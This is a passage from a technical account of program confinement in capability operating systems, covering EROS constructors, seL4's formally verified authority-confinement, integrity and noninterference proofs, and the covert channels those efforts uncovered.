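The first set starts with P alone and grows as the system runs. Whenever a program in the set writes to an object or sends it a message, that object joins the set, and whenever a program reads an object in the set, the program joins too. This rule is deliberately cautious. If the tax program writes a line to a log and the author's program reads the log, the author's program counts as mutated even if it ignores what it read.

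### Calculating what a program could mutate

The second set has to allow for everything that programs might do later, including passing capabilities to one another. A simplified calculation starts from the capabilities that each object holds, and assumes that every program passes on whatever it can:

1. Every program has all rights to itself. This stands for the objects it may create later, since it will have full control of those.
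2. If X can fetch capabilities from Y through an ordinary capability, X might gain anything that Y might hold.
3. If X can fetch from Y only through a weak capability, X might gain a weak, read-only version of anything that Y might hold.
4. If X can store capabilities in Y or send Y messages, Y might gain anything that X might hold.

Applying these rules repeatedly until they add nothing new produces a graph of potential access. The process must end because the numbers of objects and rights are finite. The set mutable(P) then starts with P and repeatedly adds every object that a member could write to or send a message to, and every program that could read a member, until there is nothing left to add.

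For example, the author's program can store capabilities in his directory of tax tables, which the tax program can read. We first leave out the customer and assume that the tax program's capability to the directory is read-only but not weak. By rule 4, the directory might gain anything the author's program holds, which by rule 1 includes full rights to the author's program itself. By rule 2, the tax program might gain those rights from the directory. The author's program is therefore in mutable(P). This corresponds to a real leak, in which the tax program fetches a writable capability that the author has put in the directory.

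If the tax program's capability is weak as well as read-only, rule 3 applies instead of rule 2. The tax program might then gain permission to read the author's objects, but not to write to them. The author's program has no capability to read the tax program, so mutable(P) contains only P, and the tax program can't send data to the author.

Including the customer complicates the calculation. Her shell can send messages to the tax program and may also be able to call the author's program. By rule 4, the tax program might then gain the shell's capability for the author's program, which puts the author's program back in mutable(P). This result is correct, because her shell could pass the capability on, but she would then have supplied the channel herself. The requirement therefore excludes the links that the customer provides and concerns only whether the remaining capabilities let the program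 affect anything outside itself.

### The checks on starting capabilities

Nobody has to calculate the whole graph each time a customer wants a tax program. When the constructor creates an instance, no outsider holds a capability for it yet, so any unauthorized path out must begin with one of the capabilities that the author installed. The constructor only has to look at those:

| Starting capability | Result |
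|---|---|
| Read-only and weak, for a directory of tax tables | Passes |
| Read-only but not weak, for the same directory | Fails, because the program could fetch a writable capability |
| Weak but writable, for one of the author's files | Fails, because the program could write to the file |
| For sending messages to the author's printing service | Fails, unless the customer authorizes it |
| For another constructor, such as a currency converter's, whose own instances are confined | Passes |

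The last case relies on more than the graph. A constructor is a running program, so a cautious analysis would count any message to it as a possible leak. The customer can accept a genuine constructor because it is trusted system code that doesn't pass her requests on to the author.

If every starting capability passes, the instance can't gain a way to write or send anything outside by fetching capabilities or creating objects. An instance of the currency converter begins under the same restrictions. The only remaining ways to send data out are the capabilities that the customer supplies and whatever the instance obtains through them.

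### The theorem and its induction

This argument depends on the calculation never missing a path, however long the system runs. The central theorem states that for any sequence of operations starting from state S₀,

mutated(P) ⊆ mutable(P, S₀).

In words, everything P has influenced was in the set of things it could influence, as calculated at the start. Objects created later count as part of the program that created them.

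The proof is by induction on the number of operations. Before the first operation, P has influenced only itself, and P is in both sets. Suppose the theorem has held up to some point, and that the graph of potential access has not grown beyond the one calculated at the start. The next operation must be one of a few kinds:

- *A program reads or writes data.* It needed a capability to do so, and that capability is already in the graph. If a mutated program writes to an object, that object is already in mutable(P). If a program reads a mutated object, the program is already there too. No capability has moved, so the graph stays within its original limits.
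- *A program fetches, stores or sends a capability.* Some object now holds a capability that it didn't hold before, but rules 2 to 4 have already allowed for this. The operation can also carry information, and the same argument as for data covers that.
- *A program creates an object.* The new object starts with nothing that its creator couldn't give it, and rule 1 has already allowed for whatever others may do with it.
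- *A program deletes an object or a capability.* This only removes arrows from the graph.

The theorem therefore still holds after the operation, and so after any number of operations. This is why the result of the constructor's check stays valid. Programs can pass capabilities around after the check, but they can't create a path that wasn't already included as possible in the calculation.

The proof also addresses the old claim that capability systems can't confine programs because holders can copy capabilities. The calculation assumes that every holder makes as many copies as it can, and a program that passes the checks still can't send information out.

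### The gap between the model and the code

The proof models the kernel's operations as mathematical rules, but it doesn't show that the EROS kernel, a program written mostly in C, follows those rules. If a programmer forgot to weaken capabilities in one rarely used part of the kernel, the theorem would still be true, but the tax program could leak the accounts.

Shapiro described the evidence more generously. When Brunswick asked whether the check really worked, Shapiro said that there was a proof of the algorithm and "a fairly serious model checking effort on the real code". He said this effort confirmed that the code satisfied the model, though there might still be bugs. He was probably referring to Chen and Shapiro (2004), who ran an analysis tool called MOPS on the EROS source code, partly to learn whether it was practical to run on every build. MOPS checks temporal safety properties,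 which are rules about the order of a program's operations, such as never using memory after releasing it. Such a tool can find real mistakes, but code can obey all the rules it checks and still depart from the model in a way no rule covers. By contrast, *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, proves limits on authority that hold for the seL4 kernel's C code itself.

The proof itself could also contain a mistake, because people had written and checked it by hand. It is easy to overlook a case in an induction with many kinds of operation and several kinds of object. M. Scott Doerrie, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, where Shapiro had moved, later produced a version that a computer can check. His dissertation, *Confidence in Confinement*, uses the proof assistant Coq, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. Doerrie calls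 his proof "axiom-free", meaning that he added no unproved assumptions to that logic. This leaves much less reason to doubt the mathematics. But like the earlier proof, his is about a model of capability systems, so it can't show that the EROS kernel, or any other kernel, follows the model.

### Capabilities can't leak through covert channels

Shapiro and Weber's model also leaves out covert channels. It treats a program that only reads a file as sending nothing to anyone. But Brunswick worried that someone might observe a confined program's pattern of reads, and Mullen's demonstration on Multics worked this way.

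Shapiro accepted that covert channels make it impossible to confine data absolutely, but argued that a system can still confine capabilities. The tax program could signal the customer's income to its author by timing its disk reads, but the author would receive only bits. EROS has no operation that turns bits into a capability, so he can't use them to open her accounts file himself. Amoeba's password capabilities, by contrast, could leak through a covert channel.

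The tax program could still act as the author's agent by reading whatever he asked for and signalling it to him. It could do this only until the customer deleted the instance, whereas a stolen capability might keep working after that.

Shapiro also told the Hurd developers that covert channels can be used only to disclose information, not to steal it, because a program that already has access must take part. Brunswick doubted that this helps much when an attacker can exploit a bug to take over such a program. Wijnen (2005), a developer on the same list, replied that an attacker who breaks into his web server still can't get his private files through a covert channel, since none of the programs that can read those files would send them. This limits the damage, but it does little to protect the customer, who has to give the tax program her accounts for it to do its job.

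### The Hurd developers' objection

In 2006 the argument on the Hurd mailing list moved from whether the constructor works to whether a free-software system should have one. Like the factory, the constructor also protects the author's program from the customer, who can't read its code or see what it does internally, even on her own computer.

Marcus Brinkmann, one of the Hurd's developers, distinguished two kinds of confinement. In what he called trivial confinement, the new program has only the capabilities its parent gives it, as with Dennis and Van Horn's inferior sphere. In non-trivial confinement, which EROS constructors provide, the program can't leak data but also holds capabilities that its parent lacks, such as one for the author's secret method. In *Challenge*, Brinkmann (2006) invited the list to propose a specific use for non-trivial confinement that would benefit the Hurd as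 a free, general-purpose system and that no other mechanism could serve. He suspected there was none, and argued that a strict hierarchy of parent and child processes was enough for the Hurd.

Brinkmann objected to the extra capabilities because they let a program escape its parent's control. The Hurd's `rpctrace` tool monitored a program by replacing each of its capabilities with a forwarder. The Hurd could also run a program inside a second complete copy of the operating system, called a sub-hurd, or give it a substitute file server that makes the user appear to have more rights than she does. A parent might likewise supply its own space bank to limit how much storage a program can take. A program with capabilities from elsewhere can bypass the forwarders, or detect the substitute space bank and refuse to run. Brinkmann thought that a system should allow debugging by default, and that users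 should not give up this right involuntarily.

Shapiro answered the examples one by one. A confined program can't send anything past its boundary, so in his view the parent has no need to monitor what happens inside it. He thought that unconfined programs would be rare, because most programs in such a system would refuse to run them, and that those important enough to justify the exception ought to resist tracing. Replacing a program's space bank breaks the guarantees that the program depends on, and Shapiro considered this a security violation unless the person doing it also had the right to replace the whole program. He said that the constructor prevents debugging only when the program's author has not consented to it. His main argument was based on consent, since the author offers the program on certain terms and the customer can decline them.

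That argument is strongest when she has other tax programs to choose from, because her consent means much less if her employer or the tax office requires a particular one. Brinkmann had raised a related problem, that people stop using an option if it breaks the programs they expect to work. Eric Northup, another participant, concluded that the system should not let programs authenticate low-level services at all, because publishers could use this for digital rights management (DRM), which restricts what people can do with files they have bought. For instance, a music player could refuse to play a song unless it was connected to an approved sound driver that wouldn't record the song. Shapiro replied in June 2006 that a DRM program checking its driver and a constructor checking its space bank perform the same operation, so a system can't permit one and forbid the other.

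He seems to be right about the mechanism, and the customer sometimes needs it too. A program that holds her encryption keys is safer if it can make sure that nobody else has access to its memory. But his reply doesn't show that every program should have this power over the person who runs it. Lampson's problem doesn't require it either, since it leaves out how to protect the service from the customer. If the author lets her read his program and tables, she can confine the program by giving it only the capabilities she chooses, and still inspect it as closely as she likes. Non-trivial confinement is necessary when the author wants to keep something secret from her.

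Even then, the constructor doesn't protect the author from someone who controls the whole machine. The machine's owner could install a modified EROS kernel that lets her look inside any program. To guard against that, the author would need some assurance about which kernel the owner's computer is running, for example from a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that outsiders can use to verify what software a computer has started.

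## The seL4 proof that authority stays within a policy

EROS left a gap between its model and its code, and researchers in Sydney closed most of it in seL4, a later kernel that EROS influenced. They first proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes. In 2011 they used that result to prove that programs cannot gain more authority than the system designer's written policy allows.

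### From specification to code

seL4 is a microkernel. It manages threads, address spaces, messages and interrupts, and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, where mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. The kernel doesn't even decide how to use free memory. At startup it gives the first program capabilities for all of it, and any program that wants a new kernel object, such as a table for capabilities, has to supply the memory. A proof about who can hold which capabilities therefore also covers who can use which memory.

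The central proof about seL4 establishes functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's code implements its specification. The abstract specification states what each system call does, and the C code carries it out. The code refines the specification if the specification permits everything the code can do. As Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, many properties that hold for a specification then hold for the code too, including any rule about what must be true after a system call, given what was true before it. If a programmer had left out a required check in one rarely used call, the refinement proof would have failed. The proof took 11 person-years, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every step. But it shows only that the code does what the specification permits, and the specification might itself let authority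 spread too far.

### The take-grant models

*Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, by Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, examines how authority spreads in a simplified model of seL4. The paper and the proofs in this section use "authority" to mean the rights that capabilities directly confer, which Miller and Shapiro would call permission.

The seL4 proof uses a variant of take-grant, a graph model that Lipton and Snyder proposed in 1977. In the original model, a program with the take right over an object can fetch the object's capabilities, and a program with the grant right can give the object copies of its own. The seL4 variant has no take right, because in seL4 the sender's capabilities authorize every transfer. A program also needs a capability to create objects, since creating one uses memory.

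The bound comes from ignoring every arrow without the Grant right and treating the remaining arrows as two-way links. Objects connected by a chain of these links form one subsystem. The links must be two-way because a program X that can grant to both Y and itself can give Y a copy of its capability for X, which lets Y grant to X. Elkaduwe and colleagues proved that objects in different subsystems can never pass capabilities to each other, and that a subsystem's combined authority over an existing object never grows.

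In the paper's example, a trusted program called the resource manager sets up two subsystems. They count as one subsystem as long as it can grant capabilities to both, so it finishes by deleting its own capabilities for them and exiting. Each of the two keeps a capability to write to the other. The theorem still applies, because writing moves data and not capabilities. But if one subsystem contained the tax program and the other its author's program, the tax program could write the accounts to the author. Authority confinement prevents subsystems from gaining authority beyond the initial arrangement, so it confines data only if the designer chooses an arrangement with no path from the tax program to its author.

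Boyton's *A Verified Shared Capability Model* (2009) brought the model closer to the real kernel. In seL4, two threads can share a table of capabilities. If A may grant to B, and B shares its table with C, then a capability that A sends to B also reaches C, although A has no right to grant to C. Boyton's model includes such sharing and counts it as a link between subsystems. It also lets programs delete objects. Since the kernel can reuse a deleted object's memory, the guarantee about two objects holds only while both exist.

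Boyton also proved that if no chain of read and write capabilities can carry data from one subsystem to another now, none will ever be able to. This is close to what the customer wants for overt channels, but it was still a result about a model.

### Why the kernel did not fit take-grant

The researchers planned to prove that the kernel refines such a model. The work exposed a flaw in an early version of the specification. The kernel checked a capability transfer at the start, but could finish an interrupted transfer without checking again, even if someone had revoked the sender's right in the meantime. The designers fixed the flaw.

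They did not complete the proof, however. Sewell and colleagues describe two attempts to show that seL4 refines take-grant directly. Both got stuck because one kernel call can correspond to several take-grant steps. Moving a capability between tables, for example, is a grant followed by a removal. Each step in the model requires certain capabilities to be present, but an earlier step in the same call may have moved or deleted one of them. A legitimate call can therefore include a step that the model does not allow. The take-grant files are still available, but a reply in the seL4 forum thread *Secure Access Controller Artifacts* describes them as disconnected from the other seL4 proofs.

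But take-grant gives a fixed upper bound on authority. Sewell and colleagues found they could compare the kernel's state with a fixed bound before and after each call, and ignore what happened in between.

### Labels and seven kinds of authority

A running system can easily contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, too many for anyone to write a bound object by object. The designer therefore groups objects under labels, usually one for each component. The tax program's label would cover its threads, its private memory and its tables of capabilities. The policy is a graph whose arrows run between labels, and each arrow carries one of seven kinds of authority:

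| Authority | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Read | Reading a region of memory |
| Write | Writing to a region of memory |
| Send | Sending messages through an endpoint |
| Receive | Receiving messages from an endpoint |
| Grant | Sending capabilities along with messages |
| Reset | Resetting an endpoint, which removes waiting senders and receivers |
| Everything | Anything else, which the proof treats as complete control |

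Every capability for an endpoint gives its holder Reset authority, even if it carries no other rights. Klein and colleagues later split Send into two kinds and renamed Everything to Control.

A policy for the tax program could look like this, leaving out each program's authority over itself:

| Holder | Accounts | Tax tables | Endpoint for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's shell | Read, Write | | Receive, Reset |
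| Tax program | Read | Read | Send, Reset |
| Author's program | | Read, Write | |

The tables here are in ordinary memory, which can't hold capabilities, so read-only access is safe without the transitive restriction that directories need.

A kernel state refines the policy if, after objects are replaced with their labels, every authority in the state also appears in the policy. This authority includes more than capabilities, because a program can also reach memory through page tables that are already in place. A thread waiting to send a message also has authority merely by waiting, since the kernel, for speed, doesn't recheck the thread's capability when the message goes through.

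The policy exists only in the proof. The kernel never reads it and checks only capabilities, as it would in any other system.

### Which policies are well-formed

Some policies can't serve as a bound, because they give a program enough authority to break them. Sewell and colleagues therefore require the policy to be well-formed for the subject, the label of the program that is currently running:

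1. The subject has every kind of authority over itself.
2. The subject does not have Everything over any other label.
3. If one label can send capabilities through an endpoint and another can receive from it, each has Everything over the other.
4. If an interrupt can deliver a message somewhere, the subject may send there too. An interrupt can arrive while any program is running, and the proof attributes its effects to that program.

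The third condition, about Grant, is the most restrictive. Combined with the second, it means the subject can't exchange capabilities with any program under another label.

Sending is a problem because a sender that puts a capability into a receiver's table may be able to take it away later, which gives the sender some control over the receiver. The problem with receiving is how the proof assigns actions to programs. If a sender is already waiting, the transfer happens when the receiver makes its call, so the receiver appears to have created new rights for itself. Sewell and colleagues thought they could relax the condition in both directions by making the proof more complicated, but had not yet needed to.

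The condition rules out an ordinary practice in KeyKOS, where the customer gets an instance of the tax program and then sends it a key for her accounts. On seL4, if her shell could send capabilities to the tax program in messages, the policy would not be well-formed for the tax program, and the theorems would not apply to it. A trusted program could instead install the capability before the tax program starts, or the shell could send the accounts as plain data.

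### The two theorems

Let p be a policy, s the kernel's state before a system call or interrupt, and s′ its state afterwards. Write refined(p, s) if p is well-formed for the running program and s refines p. The first theorem, authority confinement, is

refined(p, s) ⇒ refined(p, s′).

In words, if the policy was an upper bound on all authority before the call, it still is afterwards. The second theorem, integrity, is

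refined(p, s) ⇒ integrity(p, s, s′),

where integrity(p, s, s′) means that every change between the two states is one that the policy allows the running program to make. Both theorems also assume that certain basic facts about the kernel's data structures hold, but the functional correctness proof had already established those.

Under the integrity theorem, a program may change anything with its own label in any way. It may change another program's memory if it has Write. If it has Send for an endpoint, it may also change the registers and message buffer of a thread waiting there, but only by completing delivery of a message. A few similar rules cover other operations, such as receiving messages and resetting endpoints. The kernel must leave everything else unchanged.

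Together, the integrity and authority confinement theorems cover a series of calls. Authority confinement guarantees that the conditions for both theorems still hold after each call by the same program, so they also apply to its next call. When another program takes over, the policy must also be well-formed for that program. Integrity is transitive, so if each call makes only permitted changes, the whole series does too.

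Under the policy in the table, the tax program can therefore never gain permission to write to the tax tables, and the kernel will never change them or the author's memory on the program's behalf. This holds whatever the tax program's code does, and it applies to the kernel's actual C code.

The theorems don't fully confine the accounts, because integrity restricts only changes. The author's program may change its own memory in any way, so a kernel that copied the accounts into that memory during one of the program's system calls would satisfy both theorems. A separate proof of confidentiality, published in 2013, rules this out.

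### The secure access controller

Sewell and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a device that Andronick, Greenaway and Elphinstone had designed the year before in *Towards proving security in the presence of large untrusted components*. The device lets a user with one terminal connect to several networks of different security classifications, selecting one at a time. It must never carry data from one network to another, even if all the networks are malicious and work together. The designers assume that the terminal itself won't pass data between networks.

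With two classified networks, A and B, the device has four software components:

| Component | Job | Covered by the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Passes traffic between the terminal and the selected network | Yes |
| Controller | Provides a web page for selecting a network | Yes |
| Timer | Sends clock ticks to the other components | Yes |
| Router manager | Replaces the router when the user switches networks | No |

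The router is in much the same position as the tax program. It runs Linux, which has millions of lines of code, and handles secret data from A that must not reach B. While it is connected to A, it has no capability for B. When the user switches, the router manager deletes the router, clears its memory and wipes any leftover data from the network card on the terminal's side. It then creates a new router with access to B. The router meets Lampson's requirement of memorylessness because no instance survives a switch.

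The router manager has access to both networks and complete control over the router. This gives it Everything over another label, so the policy is not well-formed when the manager is the subject. Changing the policy wouldn't help, because the manager needs this authority for its job. It could connect one router to both networks at once, and no check on capabilities would stop it. The only way to rule this out is to examine what its code does.

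The proof of the whole device therefore has to alternate between two methods. While the timer, the controller or the router is running, the theorems limit what can change, so nobody has to examine the component's code. When the manager runs, the verifier works out from its program exactly what state it leaves behind. If the manager has connected the new router to a different network, the old policy no longer fits, so the verifier writes a new one and applies the theorems again from that state.

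Andronick and colleagues had already used a model of the device to reason about the manager. They wrote the manager's behaviour as a short list of instructions and let the untrusted components do anything their capabilities permitted, in any order. They marked network A as contaminated. Any component that read from something contaminated became contaminated, as did anything a contaminated component wrote to. They then proved in Isabelle/HOL that network B never becomes contaminated.

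Much of the difficulty was in the moments when the manager is halfway through a switch. For example, the router must be clean just before the manager gives it access to B, and the proof has to establish this from the fact that the manager deleted the old router several instructions earlier. Someone with little experience of Isabelle/HOL completed the proof in about six weeks. Modelling the device in SPIN, an automatic model checker, took less than a day, but the researchers had to simplify the final design before SPIN could handle it.

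This design reduces the code that people must trust while the device is running to about 1,500 lines for the manager and 7,500 for the kernel. But Andronick and colleagues had not proved that the manager's C code behaves like the list of instructions. *Whole-system assurance*, an older Trustworthy Systems project page, reports combining the kernel's proofs with a model of trusted code only for very simple two-component systems. It lists a terminal for several security levels as ongoing work.

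The network cards are a further weakness. A card can write directly to memory, and in this device untrusted Linux code controls the cards. The design relies on a hardware unit, the I/O MMU, to restrict which memory each card can reach. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, the proofs do not cover this unit in any verified version of seL4. The theorems therefore do not rule out the kernel setting it up wrongly, which could let the router use a card to overwrite another component's memory.

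### Effort and assumptions

The proofs of the two theorems, including the example, took 10,500 lines of Isabelle/HOL. Sewell and colleagues finished them in four months with about 10 person-months of work (Klein and colleagues later put it at 7.4). This was far less work than the functional correctness proof had taken, because they could prove the theorems about the specification and use refinement to transfer them to the code.

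The integrity proof uncovered no behaviour that broke integrity and required no changes to the kernel, partly because an earlier proof had already uncovered a few access control violations. Those violations involved rights that made little sense, such as read-only capabilities for threads, and the designers had removed those rights. Ryan Barry of UNSW Sydney has since proved integrity for the RISC-V version of the kernel, according to RISC-V International's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021).

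The theorems depend on the same assumptions as the functional correctness proof, including that the hardware works as described and that the kernel's assembly and startup code is correct. Heiser adds that the verification covers only systems running on a single processor core. The formal models don't represent time, so timing channels remain open.

The system must also start in a state that refines the policy. Klein and colleagues describe an initializer, a program that at startup reads a list of objects and capabilities and creates them. They proved that its design either produces the listed arrangement or halts the system, but had not yet proved that its C code follows the design.

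### A fixed policy and a customer's question

The access controller's designers knew every component before the device was switched on, so they could write one policy for each arrangement and check it in advance. A KeyKOS customer can instead query a factory about a stranger's program while the system is running. seL4 has no system call for such a query because the kernel contains no information about the policy.

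Someone could write a factory for seL4 as an ordinary program. It would have to create each instance and fill its table of capabilities, so it would have Everything authority over the instance. As with the router manager, the theorems would not cover the factory while it was running, and showing that it checks for holes correctly would take a separate proof. Once the instance was running, the theorems could guarantee that it stayed within the bound the factory had set, as long as nobody could send it further capabilities.

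## Noninterference as a stricter definition of confinement

A program can leak data even if no program gains authority, as object deletion in seL4 shows. Several programs can hold capabilities for the same kernel object, and the kernel destroys the object when a program deletes the last one. Suppose the tax program and its author's program each hold a capability for an object that lets the author notify the tax program of new rates but carries nothing back. The tax program deletes its capability to send a 1 and keeps it to send a 0. The author's program then deletes its own capability, which destroys the object only if the tax program has already deleted its capability. If the author's program can detect whether the object was destroyed, it has received a bit.

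Neither program gained a capability, so authority confinement held throughout. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) came across this channel early in the work described in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, while trying to prove a form of noninterference. This property limits what a program can observe rather than which capabilities it can hold. Nobody had explicitly considered the channel before, although some of the people involved had worked on seL4 for years.

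### Comparing runs with and without the tax program

Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if no action by the first can influence what the second later sees.

To apply this to the tax program, let α be any sequence of actions by all the programs on the machine. Let purge(α) be the same sequence without the tax program's actions, and let out(α) be what the author's program sees at the end. The tax program does not interfere with the author's program if, for every α,

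out(α) = out(purge(α)).

In the deletion example, the tax program deletes its capability, and then the author's program deletes its own. These two actions make up α, and only the second remains in purge(α). The object is gone after α but still exists after purge(α), so if the author's program can tell whether the object exists, the two sides of the equation differ and the system fails the test. The definition doesn't limit what the customer sees, which fits Lampson's rule that a confined program may return anything to its caller.

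Noninterference doesn't require the complete list of channels that Lampson's own solution needed, because any difference in what the author sees counts as a violation, whatever caused it. This covers leaks through a file lock, a disk quota or a deleted capability. The definition does require a complete model of the system. Purdue's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, stresses the paper's distinction between the model, which describes what the system does, and the policy, which sets the requirements. If the model leaves out the disk quota, a proof of noninterference can succeed even though the quota leaks information.

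### Data that passes through a third program

The original definition of noninterference is too strict for some reasonable policies. Suppose the tax program may send its result to the customer's shell, and the shell may send a bill to the author, but the tax program may not send anything directly to the author. The bill depends on the number of transactions, which the shell receives from the tax program. If we purge the tax program's actions, the bill changes, so the system fails the test even though every transfer followed the policy.

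Such a policy is intransitive, because the tax program may send to the shell and the shell may send to the author, but the tax program may not send directly to the author. Haigh and Young adapted noninterference to intransitive policies in 1987, and John Rushby developed the idea in a 1992 report, *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*. Reid, in reading notes with the same title, considers Rushby's version the accepted extension. Rushby's version keeps an action in the sequence if its effects could reach the observer through a chain of permitted transfers. The tax program's actions then count for the author only if the shell runs afterwards and could pass something on.

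This leaves the shell responsible for preventing leaks. If the tax program hides account numbers in its result and the shell forwards the result to the program's author, the system still satisfies intransitive noninterference. Ron van der Meyden has also argued that definitions based on purging are too weak for certain intransitive policies, and has proposed stronger definitions.

### Two machines that differ only in a secret

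Murray and colleagues used a variant called nonleakage, which David von Oheimb introduced in 2004. It compares two machines that start out identical except for a secret, such as an income of $58,000 on one and $85,000 on the other. It removes no actions, and it requires that nothing available to the author's program reveal which machine it is on.

The definition of noninterference used for seL4 does not purge the tax program's turns, because of how seL4 schedules programs when it has to keep them apart. Programs and the kernel objects they use belong to partitions, which take turns on the processor according to a fixed schedule. Every partition may know the schedule, and so how often the others have run. Purging the tax program's turns would mean trying to hide something that the program's author already knows.

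Write same(p, s, t) if everything that partition p may observe is identical in states s and t. In slightly simplified notation, nonleakage requires that for all states s and t that the system can reach, every partition p and every number of steps n,

same(scheduler, s, t) ∧ same(q, s, t) for every q in sources(n, s, p) ⇒ same(p, s′, t′),

where s′ and t′ are any states that the two machines reach after n steps. The terms mean the following:

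- *s and t* are the two machines' starting states, here with different incomes in the tax program's memory.
- *same(scheduler, s, t)* means that the same partition is running on both machines, with the same amount of its turn left.
- *n* counts steps. One step is everything a partition does between two ticks of the kernel's timer, or the scheduler's own work at a tick.
- *sources(n, s, p)* is the set of partitions that may pass information to p during those n steps, directly or through others. It always includes p.
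- *same(p, s′, t′)* is the conclusion, that p still can't tell the two machines apart.

The set of sources depends on the order in which partitions run. Suppose the tax program may write to the shell's memory, the shell may write to the author's, and there are no other links. To find the author's sources over two turns, we start with the author's program alone and work backwards from the last turn. If the shell runs last, it joins the set because it may write to the author's memory. If the tax program ran before it, the tax program joins too because it may write to the shell's memory. The two machines must then agree on the tax program's data as well, so nonleakage does not rule out the income reaching the author.

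If the shell runs first and the tax program second, the tax program doesn't join the set of programs whose information can reach the author. It isn't allowed to send to the author directly, and the shell doesn't run again to pass anything on. The incomes on the two machines may therefore differ, and nonleakage requires that the author's program still see the same thing on both.

The scheduler needs special treatment because it affects every partition by deciding when each one runs. If partitions could influence the scheduler, data could pass through the scheduler from any partition to any other. The policy therefore lets the scheduler send to all partitions but lets none of them send to it.

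### The condition for a single step

A proof can't examine runs of every length one by one. A year earlier, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, had proved that nonleakage is equivalent to a condition on single steps, called an unwinding condition. Let r be the partition that is running, and write r → p if the policy lets r send information to p. For every pair of reachable states s and t, and every p,

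same(p, s, t) ∧ same(scheduler, s, t) ∧ (r → p ⇒ same(r, s, t)) ⇒ same(p, s′, t′),

where s′ and t′ are now the states after one step. In words, what p can observe after a step may depend only on what it could observe before, on the scheduler, and on the running partition if that partition may send to p.

The deletion example violates this condition. Let s be a state in which the tax program still has its capability, and t a state in which the tax program has deleted it. The author's program is running and can't yet distinguish s from t. When the author's program deletes its own capability, the kernel destroys the object only in t, and the author's program may then see a difference. Trying to prove the condition for the delete operation exposes this channel, even if nobody was looking for it.

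The proof of the condition for seL4 has three cases. If p is the scheduler, the fixed schedule makes the condition easy to prove. If the running partition may not send to p, the 2011 integrity theorem shows that nothing p can observe changes. Most of the work went into the third case, where the running partition may send to p. The researchers had to show that the kernel then reveals nothing from any other partition.

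Sending a notification was one of the hardest operations to verify. The kernel must check whether anyone is waiting at the receiving end, but the sender must not find out. The researchers therefore checked every possible state of the receiving end and proved that the sender observes the same result each time. They also had to prove that switching between partitions leaves nothing behind in the processor's registers, or in a page of memory that the kernel on Arm shares among all threads and rewrites for whichever one is running.

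### From an authority policy to a flow policy

Murray and colleagues derive the arrows in the flow policy from the authority policy that the designer has already written for the integrity proof. Each label in that policy becomes a partition. They first work out each partition's extent, which is the set of labels it can get information from, either by reading them or through a system call whose result reveals something the kernel read from them. They then draw an arrow from A to B if A has the authority to affect anything in B's extent.

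In their example, which fits the tax program, one partition can send notifications to a second, and the second can read a page of the first one's memory. Let the first be the author's program, with tax tables on the shared page, and the second the tax program:

| Partition | Extent | May send information to |
|---|---|---|
| Author's program | Itself | Tax program |
| Tax program | Itself and the author's program | Nobody else |

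The author's program can change its own memory, which is in the tax program's extent, so an arrow runs from the author's program to the tax program. No arrow runs back, because the tax program can only read the author's memory. If the two shared an endpoint where the sender must wait for the receiver, the calculation would produce arrows both ways, since the sender learns when the receiver was ready.

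The designer makes this calculation once, for the state in which the system starts. If the tax program could later gain permission to write to the author's memory, the result would lack an arrow that the system had acquired. Authority confinement rules this out, and the proof can't do without it. Apart from some basic facts about the kernel's data structures, the 2013 theorem has the form

authority within a well-formed policy ∧ only timer interrupts ∧ safe crossing capabilities ⇒ nonleakage,

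where everything on the left has to hold only in the starting state. The second and third conditions deal with channels that authority confinement leaves open.

### What the 2013 proof took

The theorem applies to the 8,830 lines of C that made up the kernel at the time. The proof has 27,756 lines, more than twice as many as the integrity proof, and took about 51 person-months over 21 months. About 26 person-months went into the information flow proof itself, two into the new scheduler, and about 23 into making the kernel's specification more exact.

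That last task was necessary because refinement doesn't automatically preserve secrecy. A specification may leave a choice open, for example by allowing a system call to return any unused number. Code that returns an even number for customers with high incomes and an odd one for everyone else would satisfy this specification but leak one bit per call. The researchers therefore had to remove every open choice whose outcome a program could see, then repair the functional correctness and integrity proofs.

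Apart from the scheduler, the C code needed only one minor change, which made the proof simpler. The researchers dealt with the other channels by restricting how people may set up the system:

| Channel | Remedy | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the last capability for an object has a different effect from deleting an earlier one | At startup, put a spare copy of each capability that crosses a partition boundary in a table no program can reach | Links between partitions are permanent |
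| The kernel doesn't keep one partition's interrupts separate from another's | Disable all interrupts except the kernel's timer | Device drivers must keep checking their devices (polling) |
| The old scheduler chose threads by priority, so whether one program was ready to run could affect when another ran | Give partitions turns of fixed length in a fixed order | The processor sits idle when a partition has nothing to do |

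The spare copies work because no program can delete them, so the tax program's capability and the author's are never the last ones. Deleting either therefore has the same effect whatever the other program has done. But neither program can ever destroy the link between them, because destroying even a one-way link would signal in both directions.

The theorem also assumes that devices don't access memory directly, as the network cards in the access controller do.

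These restrictions are common in separation kernels, small kernels built to keep fixed partitions apart. But Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, call the loss of interrupts a severe restriction for many users. They add that nobody had proved a weaker form of the theorem for users who need interrupts and care only about keeping memory separate, though one may well be provable.

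### A channel outside the model

Murray and colleagues warned that their proof might miss a channel through hardware that the kernel never reads. Their example was someone adapting seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgetting to clear them when switching partitions. Within a month, according to Murray and van Oorschot, Anna Lyons found a channel of this kind on the Arm processor for which the researchers had already verified the kernel.

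That processor has instructions for updating memory in two parts, a load and a later store that succeeds only if nothing has intervened. The processor records whether such an update is under way, and seL4 didn't clear this record when it switched threads. One thread could conceivably signal another by starting an update or not, and the other could detect which by attempting a store. The kernel never used this record, so the hardware model left it out.

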